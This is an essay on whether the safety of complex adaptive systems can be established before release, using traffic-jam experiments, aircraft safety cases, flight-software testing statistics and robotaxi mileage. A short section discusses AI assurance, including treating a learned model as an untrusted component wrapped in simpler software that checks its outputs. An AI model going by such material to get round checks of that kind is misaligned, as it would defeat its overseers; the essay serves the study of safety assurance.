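# Whether the safety of complex adaptive systems can be established before deployment

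## What it means to show a complex adaptive system safe in advance

A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Common examples are road traffic, financial markets, ecosystems and the immune system. Even when each part is simple and well understood, the whole can show emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody designed or would guess from examining the parts one at a time.

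Engineers and regulators usually want reasons to think a system is safe before people depend on it. Those are hard to get for a complex adaptive system, because an engineer can test every part without testing whatever will cause harm. Versions of this problem have come up in aviation, nuclear power and ecology. It now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers write safety arguments for new models before releasing them, and some campaigners want superintelligence prohibited until somebody shows that it is safe. Whether anybody could show this depends a good deal on what "show", "safe" and "in advance" mean, and on whether AI is a complex adaptive system at all.

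In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, the computer scientist John Holland (2006) listed four features that these systems share. Their parts, which he called agents, act at the same time and send signals to one another. Each agent's actions depend on the signals it receives. Agents combine small routines into larger ones to cope with new situations. Agents also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance. Holland concluded that the traditional scientific approach of studying the parts and adding up their behaviour does not work for these systems, because the interactions need studying too.

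People use the term "complex adaptive system" loosely. *Complex Adaptive Systems* (1994), a chapter from the Santa Fe Institute, where much of this research began, reports that the institute's own groups used different vocabularies and disagreed about what to include. Holland doubted that the field needed sharp definitions, since biology manages well enough without a definition of "life". That is reasonable for research, but less so when people base arguments about regulation on the label.

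### Unexpected, or impossible to derive

"Emergent" can mean two things, and the difference matters to a safety engineer. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the most developed form of the strong notion to C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that some properties of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its components in isolation.

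If a dangerous behaviour were strongly emergent, even perfect knowledge of every component would not reveal it, and the only way to find out would be to build the system and watch. If it is weakly emergent, it follows from the parts and the rules by which they interact, so somebody with a good enough model and enough computing time could derive it beforehand. Undecidability rules out some general methods of derivation, and computational irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but neither implies that the whole does anything that does not follow from its parts and their interactions. Nothing known about traffic, markets or software requires strong emergence, but writers who describe complex systems as inherently unpredictable often treat weak emergence as if it were strong.

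### Cars on a ring

An experiment published by a group of Japanese physicists in 2008 shows the weak kind clearly. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions or obstacles, and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. According to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the result, traffic flowed freely at first, and then brief standstills began to move around the ring. The mathematics magazine Plus, in *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, adds that some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared roughly ten minutes after a stage of perfectly even flow.

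A jam formed on the track although no driver did anything wrong. No driver holds a speed exactly, so eventually one drifts a little close to the car ahead and eases off. The driver behind notices a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and brakes slightly harder. Each driver after that brakes harder still, until a car further back stops. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join its rear, so the jam moves backwards even though every driver is trying to go forwards.

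Physicists had the theory before they had the cars. In a standard description, the optimal-velocity model, each driver has a preferred speed V for any given gap and corrects towards it:

acceleration = a × (V(gap) − current speed)

Here a measures how quickly drivers correct their speed, and V′ measures how steeply their preferred speed rises as the gap widens. Evenly spaced traffic recovers from a small disturbance as long as V′ stays below a/2, and above that value disturbances grow. On an empty road the preferred speed hardly depends on the gap, so V′ is close to zero. As the cars close up, V′ rises, and at some density it exceeds a/2, so disturbances can grow even if no driver is careless.

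In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) used real cars to find the density at which jams form. They marked out a 314-metre ring in a baseball stadium in Nagoya and ran 19 sessions with 10 to 40 cars of one model. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams formed with 28 or more. In the jams, one cluster moved backwards at about 20 km/h, much as clusters do on real expressways. The threshold lay between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. This is equivalent to 18 to 21 cars on the earlier 230-metre ring, so the 22 cars used in that experiment exceeded the threshold.

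A computer model can find the same threshold. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) describes a simulated driver that researchers fitted to data from the 2008 ring and then placed on the larger one, where the simulated traffic broke down at 27 cars. The jam is therefore emergent only in the weak sense. It surprises the drivers and is not visible in any one of them, but a modeller can predict, to within a few cars, the number at which it will form, although doing so required data from the first ring.

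The stadium experiment shows how a safety test can mislead when the parts of a system behave differently because the test is new to them. On the first day, Tadaki and colleagues ran sessions with as many as 40 cars, and the fluctuation in speed that marks a jam did not grow with the number of cars. They concluded that the drivers had been extremely cautious and had not driven at the speed they wanted. On the second day, jams formed on the same ring with far fewer cars. If the researchers had stopped after the first day, they would have had the wrong answer about whether adding cars causes jams.

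Phantom jams, which have no apparent cause, can form even on a flat, uniform ring of road. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated this result in the United States in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), where waves appeared in every run with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. They had told drivers to concentrate on closing any gap that opened, which must have encouraged the waves. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) sets out the objection that such jams do have a cause, but nobody has looked hard enough for it. This is difficult to refute for jams on a public road, but the ring experiments make it difficult to maintain. When a single car in the 2017 experiment held to a steady average speed, the waves died down, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent and throughput rose by up to 15 per cent. In this instance at least, engineers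 could remove an emergent behaviour once they understood it.

### The safety case

Showing in advance that traffic on the ring is safe would require something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

The safety case began in British nuclear regulation. Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites in 1959, two years after the Windscale reactor fire, and operators eventually had to argue to an inspector that their plant was safe. The offshore oil industry adopted the practice after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, in which 167 people died. Railways, military equipment and some medical devices now also have safety cases. The alternative is a prescriptive regime, in which the regulator lists requirements and the operator complies with them. Prescription works when people have built similar things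 for a long time and know what to require. For something new there may be no useful list, which is why the safety case appeals to people who think about novel technology.

A safety case has four parts: a claim, its context, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the stadium ring, the claim might be that traffic will keep moving. The context would be a flat 314-metre circle with no more than 25 cars, all of one model, whose drivers aim for 30 km/h. The evidence would be the recorded sessions and the simulations. The argument would be that jams need a density above a certain threshold, that the sessions and simulations agree on roughly where that threshold lies, and that 25 cars fall below it. With 28 cars, the case would no longer hold, even though the evidence would still be true. A good deal of trouble in practice comes from applying a claim in a context that its evidence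 never covered.

The argument about density is a positive safety case because it gives a reason to expect free flow. By contrast, an observer who watched the 2008 ring for eight minutes could have accurately reported no jam, about two minutes before one formed. The value of finding no danger depends on how likely the search was to detect it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a system has a particular fault. If the test catches such faults nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about one in ninety. If it catches them one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to one in eleven, so the engineer has learned very little. Test reports rarely state the detection rate, and nobody can calculate it for behaviour that nobody has yet imagined.

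### A safety case that was wrong

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the government's inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

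The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the inquiry's figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the consultancy Risktec, summarises the inquiry's findings on the fire. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot pipe. Design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed. The danger came from a combination of changes that engineers had made over twenty years. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory sets out to explain accidents of this kind.

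Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case missed the fire hazard because its authors thought they already knew what they would find. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, and those involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway". The work therefore became what Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls "a documentary rather than analytical exercise". The authors treated 30 years without this particular fire as positive evidence of safety, though it meant only that no danger had been found.

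In the passages reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave held that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and that the loss was avoidable. He may well have been right, although he knew where the fire had probably started, unlike those who wrote the original case. The Nimrod was a favourable subject for a safety case because its parts did not learn, its drawings existed, and its safety team could consult decades of service records. Anyone who writes a safety case for a new system before it enters use has no such records, but can be just as sure from the outset that the system is safe.

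### How firmly, how safe, and before what

People who ask for proof of safety seldom mean proof in the strict sense, which is a deduction that leaves no exceptions. The condition V′ < a/2 is an example of strict proof, but it is a proof about equations and applies to real traffic only as far as real drivers behave like the equations. Engineers more often try to establish a limit on the probability of failure, such as fewer than one failure in a given number of hours of operation, at a stated level of confidence. That requires a great many trials, or a long time, under conditions that resemble the real ones, and the cautious drivers in Nagoya show how the resemblance can fail. Where neither a proof nor a probability limit is available, competent people have to examine the design, the tests and the objections, then say what they believe and why. Most safety cases combine these approaches and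 rely on judgement at the points that matter most, which is reasonable as long as nobody calls the result a proof.

"Safe" also needs a standard. British law requires operators to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, generally regards a yearly chance of death of about one in a million as broadly acceptable, and about one in ten thousand as the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. Another standard is comparison with whatever the new system replaces, by which a driverless car need only be safer than a human driver. These standards all presuppose harm that a society can count and survive, so they give little guidance when the harm is ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible.

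"Before deployment" causes the most trouble of these terms. It can mean before the public gets access, before anyone at the company that built the system uses it for real work, or before each step in a gradual expansion. Deployment also changes a complex adaptive system, so the system that needs a safety case may not exist until people have deployed it. For example, traffic on a ring road with 28 cars can behave differently from traffic with 20, so a test with 20 cars doesn't establish how 28 will behave.

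### Whether AI is a complex adaptive system

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI is a complex adaptive system. It starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from those of the parts is "not a trivial matter". Modern AI models easily fit this definition. Researchers can predict how a model's average error in training will fall as they add data and computing power, but it is much harder to predict which practical abilities will come with the lower error. For example, OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 along the same lines as its predecessors but larger, and it turned out to be able to pick up new tasks from a handful of examples.

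Kolt and colleagues also point to feedback and cascades. An algorithm that predicts house prices can change those prices, which then feed into its next predictions. Text that models write ends up on the public internet, where developers collect it, errors included, to train later models. Thousands of applications may run on one model, so a defect in that model can appear in all of them at once. They add that laws covering only foreseeable harm are poorly suited to such systems, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

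There are decent reasons to resist calling neural networks complex adaptive systems. The label can be circular, because if "complex" just means hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Some of the networks' sudden abilities may look sudden only because of how they are measured, since scores on a pass-or-fail test can jump even when the underlying skill has improved smoothly. And the units of a neural network are numbers in a calculation, which makes them very different from the drivers, traders and predators in the standard examples.

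The most serious objection is that a trained model is not adaptive. Holland's agents change over time, whereas a model consists of a fixed set of numbers, its weights, which conversations do not alter and which change only if somebody trains it further. On this view a model resembles the Nimrod more than it resembles traffic. It is complicated, and its makers may understand it badly, but it does not change while they examine it.

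A model's weights may be fixed from one release to the next, but the larger system it is deployed in does adapt. Users learn what the model will do for them and change their requests. Developers connect it to tools, give it a memory of earlier work and set it to exchange messages with other agents. They then retrain it, partly on the results. Whether harm occurs depends on this whole system of model, users, tools, other agents and retraining.

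Fixed weights do not prevent emergent behaviour even in the short run. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) rebuilt the 2008 ring in simulation, with a language model driving each of the 22 cars. Every car ran the same model, GLM-4-Flash, with the same instructions to drive steadily at about 30 km/h and never hit the car in front. Every half-second, each model wrote out its reasoning about gaps and speeds and then chose a change of speed, while separate, ordinary code prevented collisions. Stop-and-go waves still formed, although the written reasoning addressed safety throughout. At the density of the original experiment, the waves appeared once language models drove about 23 per cent of the cars and a conventional formula drove the rest. At less than half that density, no waves formed.

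This is one preprint about one small model in a simulation, and human drivers produce the same waves, so it is no evidence that AI causes worse traffic than people do. An inspector examining the models one at a time would have found 22 identical, unchanging copies, each producing sensible reasons for driving carefully. A safety case for the model alone would therefore have missed the jam, which arose only when the copies drove together on the ring.

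Complexity alone does not show that a system's safety can never be settled once and for all. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, draws on complex systems theory to call AI safety a "wicked problem", which needs continuing effort and will never have a final solution. That may well be true of AI, but traffic on a ring is also complex, and physicists predicted its jams, measured the threshold at which they form and found that one steady driver could smooth them out. It helped that the system had one kind of part and one kind of interaction, that a failure caused only a few seconds' delay, and that the physicists could run it again the next day.

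## Flight-control software and the limits of testing

Many airliners now use computers to turn a pilot's movements of the controls into movements of the wings and tail. The safety of this software should in some ways be easier to establish than that of traffic on a ring, because the software does not learn, it responds in the same way whenever exactly the same situation recurs, and its makers can spend years examining it. But a jam on the ring delayed drivers by a few seconds, whereas a flight-control failure can kill everyone on board. The software must therefore fail only very rarely, and testing is a poor way to show that failures are that rare.

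### The billion-hour target

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each. That leads to the usual target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

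The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure differently. It starts from a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, and assumes that about 100 different failures could cause an accident in a large aircraft. Dividing the limit equally among them allows each failure to cause at most one accident per billion hours.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a calculation that makes the seemingly extreme target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour look reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If one critical system just meets the target, the chance that it causes at least one such failure across the fleet in that time is about 0.1. An aircraft has many critical systems. If it had 100, and each only just met the target,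 the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures.

### How long a test would have to run

Software does not wear out. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, until somebody corrects it. But nobody knows when they will recur, because that depends on weather, pilots and sensors. Engineers can therefore treat the failures as random even though the program is deterministic.

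Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put this into a simple model. Suppose the program receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. Then:

chance of at least one failure in t hours = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Kp

If a program fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer must run the program without failure for so long that a program exactly at that limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

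The same reasoning applies to separate trials. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim of no more than three failures per thousand, and a claim of no more than one per million requires 3 million trials without a failure.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. They used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. The middle column below shows their results, and the right-hand column applies the 95 per cent rule to the hourly target.

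| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure (10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight) | Failure-free run needed (10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | about 340,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | about 34,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | about 3,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | about 34 years |

They added that test budgets for such systems rarely stretch to more than ten copies.

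Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that acts once a day needs little more than a year of testing, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can hardly be sped up.

Computers have become much faster since then. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate far more operation than before. Confidence in the results then depends on the accuracy of the simulator and on the method for judging whether each answer was right. Even a billion simulated hours are weak evidence of safety if the simulator leaves out the situation that causes the crash.

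### Finding and fixing faults

Testers normally repair the faults they find, so an assessment that ignores those repairs may underrate the program. Reliability growth models account for them by using statistics to estimate how reliable the program has become from the lengthening gaps between failures during debugging.

Butler and Finelli applied a reliability growth model to data from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed one bug, 11 per cent after two, and less than 0.1 per cent after six. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight is equivalent to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend reaches after 23 repairs.

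Testers have to find each of the 23 bugs before they can repair it. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are generous, since they assume that a trend fitted to a handful of early repairs holds for all the later ones.

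Real projects show the same diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a military-style command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and removed first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

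A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the running time without failure since the last fix, so flight software would have to start the 3 billion hours again after each fix.

### How far ahead a clean record reaches

A clean test does support a forecast, though a short one. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer gives each possible failure rate λ a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), which is the chance that a program with that rate would have produced the clean record. Averaging the forecast over all the rates gives:

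chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure the observer should put even odds on another 1,000. The probability falls to one in 11 for another 10,000 hours and to about one in a thousand for another million. The observer can be 95 per cent sure of only about the next 53 hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the best way to represent knowing nothing is open to dispute, but no choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

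Testing can establish more modest levels of reliability. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised protection system that acts only when something goes wrong with the reactor, so engineers can test it with a long series of simulated emergencies. According to Littlewood, the system must handle about 46,000 of these without failing to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and engineers ran a test on that scale after the station had received its licence.

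The licence had rested on weaker evidence. Experts agreed that it supported one in 1,000, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A review of the rest of the plant, which had a much simpler hard-wired backup, showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. The solution at Sizewell was therefore partly to lower the reliability required of the software. That is harder in an aircraft, which cannot shut down in flight and wait for repairs.

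### What belief beforehand adds

People who assess certified flight software already know something about it, and a reasonable prior belief should reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini checked how much it helps. They considered a program that needed an even chance of running for a million hours without failure but could be tested for only 1,000. A failure-free test would satisfy an observer only if they had put that chance at about 46 per cent beforehand, so nearly all of their final confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the test.

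Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful because they start from the belief that a program may have no faults. Suppose engineers have examined how a program works and are 95 per cent confident that it is fault-free. After n hours without a failure, they can expect another 10n, rather than only n. In the earlier example, the program was certain to fail eventually and the only doubt was when. Here there is a 95 per cent chance that it never will, so testing has to address only the 5 per cent chance that it will.

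Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a procedure called bootstrapping. In its first year a new type has few aircraft in service, so the maker might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can supply. A first year without failures then gives confidence for a second year with more aircraft, and so on. The earliest passengers bear the most risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethical as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

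All of this depends on the 95 per cent figure, which engineers have no obvious way to obtain. One possible source is the past success of the same methods. If a method has succeeded in every one of n projects, and the observer began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent therefore takes 18 successes in a row, and engineers would need to know that each of those 18 programs was as reliable as its makers hoped. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were still complaining about the lack of such records.

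### Three programs and a vote

Engineers guard against hardware failure by installing several copies of a part. Copying a program does not protect against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. Instead, separate teams can each write their own version, and a voting device can select the output that the majority of versions produce.

If the versions fail independently, voting among them makes failure far less likely. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, the probability that two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, the voted system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing within an hour. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

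In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them, but versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail on the same input.

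A long test might not reveal that software versions tend to fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions were independent, they would fail simultaneously at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a century of testing would probably show no simultaneous failures, and the testers would conclude that their system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

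Using separately written versions of a program generally improves reliability. One reanalysis of the Knight and Leveson data found that voting among three versions made failures five to nine times rarer. That improvement is worth having in an aircraft, but it is far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, and nobody knows how large it would be for another program.

### What certifiers rely on

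Since nobody can run the test, certifiers look mainly at how the developers worked. Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard, which grades software by the harm its failure could cause and sets objectives for how a team specifies, writes, reviews and tests it. The standard gives no failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a passage from it saying that the methods for estimating them "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

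Design rules add some protection. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says engineers should assume that any single component, however unlikely to fail, will fail during a flight, and that the aircraft must still be able to fly and land safely. Engineers also keep critical functions simple and separate, and change trusted designs a little at a time. Once an aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

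People disagree about whether following good practice shows that software meets its reliability target. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, regulators require a very low failure probability, then accept an inadequate method because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement. Some readers called this summary a caricature. Littlewood accepted that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but saw no evidence that it is sufficient.

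Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly 30 years of service have supplied the evidence. They count 27,012 commercial jets in service and no aircraft lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. (Tudor's company sells software-verification tools, which the paper recommends, though that does not affect the count.) They also reject the statistics, which treat every hour of operation as an identical trial. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without fault from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. The objection is fair, but if anything it weakens the case for demonstrating 10⁻⁹ by testing.

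The service record is good evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence for the number. If those jets fly as much as the ones in Littlewood and Strigini's fleet, they log about 90 million hours a year, and would need some 33 years to reach 3 billion even if they all ran the same program, but they run many different ones. Pooling those programs gives more hours, but a regulator can learn from them only about the average product of the method, not whether the next one will match it. The record also becomes available only after passengers have taken the risk, and Littlewood distinguished the reliability that engineers achieve from what they can demonstrate beforehand.

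### The Boeing 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor's count leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Two such accidents were the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The MAX had a new function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software implemented its requirements correctly, so no amount of testing against those requirements would have exposed the fault.

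In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an accidental MCAS activation, so it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", well short of catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause them. A real failure also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out what was happening amid several alarms that Boeing's test pilots never faced.

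Indonesia's accident investigators found that the assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong, although those assumptions followed industry guidelines. The guidelines assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

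Boeing's assessment applied a claim about pilots to a setting that the evidence for the claim did not cover, much as the cautious driving on the first day in the Nagoya stadium was little guide to ordinary driving. The single-failure rule gave no protection, because an aircraft passes it if the crew can cope, and Boeing had assumed they could. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the crashes as an egregious example of a common pattern. It attributes all software-related accidents of modern aircraft to failures in working out what the system must do to be safe, and none to mistakes in implementing those requirements.

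### Software that learns

Learned software gets its behaviour from training on examples, so no engineer writes the rules it follows. The arithmetic of testing is the same as for flight software. But the case for flight software also rests on the confidence that comes from understanding how a program works, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that learned software lacks this. Without it, engineers cannot claim the tenfold gain from prior belief and have little besides the test itself. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing and attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour give "very low confidence".

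Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that even driverless cars may need to be at least as reliable as airliners. For AI that might threaten humanity's existence, they tentatively suggest a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour, which by the 3/n rule would take over 300 million years of failure-free operation to demonstrate. Retraining adds to the problem because, on Littlewood's cautious view, a repaired program counts as a new one, and a retrained model has changed far more than a program with one line corrected.

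Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, propose treating the learned part of a system as an untrusted component and surrounding it with simpler software that checks its outputs and steps in when they are unsafe. This suits aircraft well, because ordinary code can check whether a command would exceed safe limits of speed and angle. It suits cars less well, since a checker that has to recognise pedestrians probably needs learned software too. The approach is harder still to apply to a general-purpose language model because, as they concede, correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check.

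Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless conclude that developers should give up trying to align AI models (train them to have the intended aims) and should instead engineer systems that use AI safely. This seems too strong. The case for outside checks is sound when someone can say what the checker should look for, but otherwise safety depends heavily on how the model itself behaves. They accept in their longer report that both approaches have merit. They also regard existential threats from AI as remote, which many AI researchers would dispute, but their argument about testing does not depend on that view.

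## Driverless cars and staged release

Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, but only in places and conditions that the operator has approved. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its cars use learned software to interpret sensor data, so its engineers lack the understanding that supports confidence in flight software. Their task is easier in other ways, because a car in trouble can usually stop, and because people already accept a great many deaths on the road, so a new driver has to meet a far lower standard than one failure in a billion hours. Even so, nobody found a way to establish the safety of these cars before they carried passengers, so operators released them a few at a time and watched what happened.

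### Why traffic is harder than flight

Engineers can specify fairly completely how a flight computer should respond to each movement of the controls, but nobody has specified how a car should behave on every street. For example, a car should stay out of a lane closed by cones, unless a police officer waves it through. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between what people intend and what they have specified the "semantic gap". This problem differs from that of the 737 MAX, whose engineers had a list of requirements, some of which were unsafe.

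Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for the car industry, developers look for situations that expose a weakness in the system, such as lighting in which a camera fails. They correct the weaknesses they find or keep the car out of those situations, then argue that the situations they have not found are rare enough. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on what counts as rare enough. They expect some dangerous situations to remain undiscovered in any system this complex, especially unusual combinations of circumstances.

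Burton, McDermid and colleagues point out in *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (2021) that other road users also change their behaviour in response to automated cars. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always give way may step into the road more readily. A test among people who have never encountered a driverless car is then a poor guide to traffic a year later.

Burton and colleagues examine a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable. Uber's engineers had suppressed braking in that situation to prevent false alarms, because they expected the safety driver to take over, but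 the driver was looking at her phone. The engineers had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test. Each decision would have made some sense had another safeguard worked.

### The RAND calculation

By 2015 Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to flight software, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

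Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a failure rate, and to show that it was lower than the human one. Their answers, all at 95 per cent confidence, were:

| What the driving must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
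| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Demonstrating a 5 per cent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

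### What the cars have done since

At the end of 2025 Waymo reported 170.7 million miles in four cities without a human driver. Its later figures put the total for those cities at 262.7 million by June 2026, or 271.3 million with Atlanta included. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't meet their test, which requires an unchanged system to drive that far without a death. Waymo combines miles from many software releases and does not report deaths separately. It also drove these miles after release, as part of a public service.

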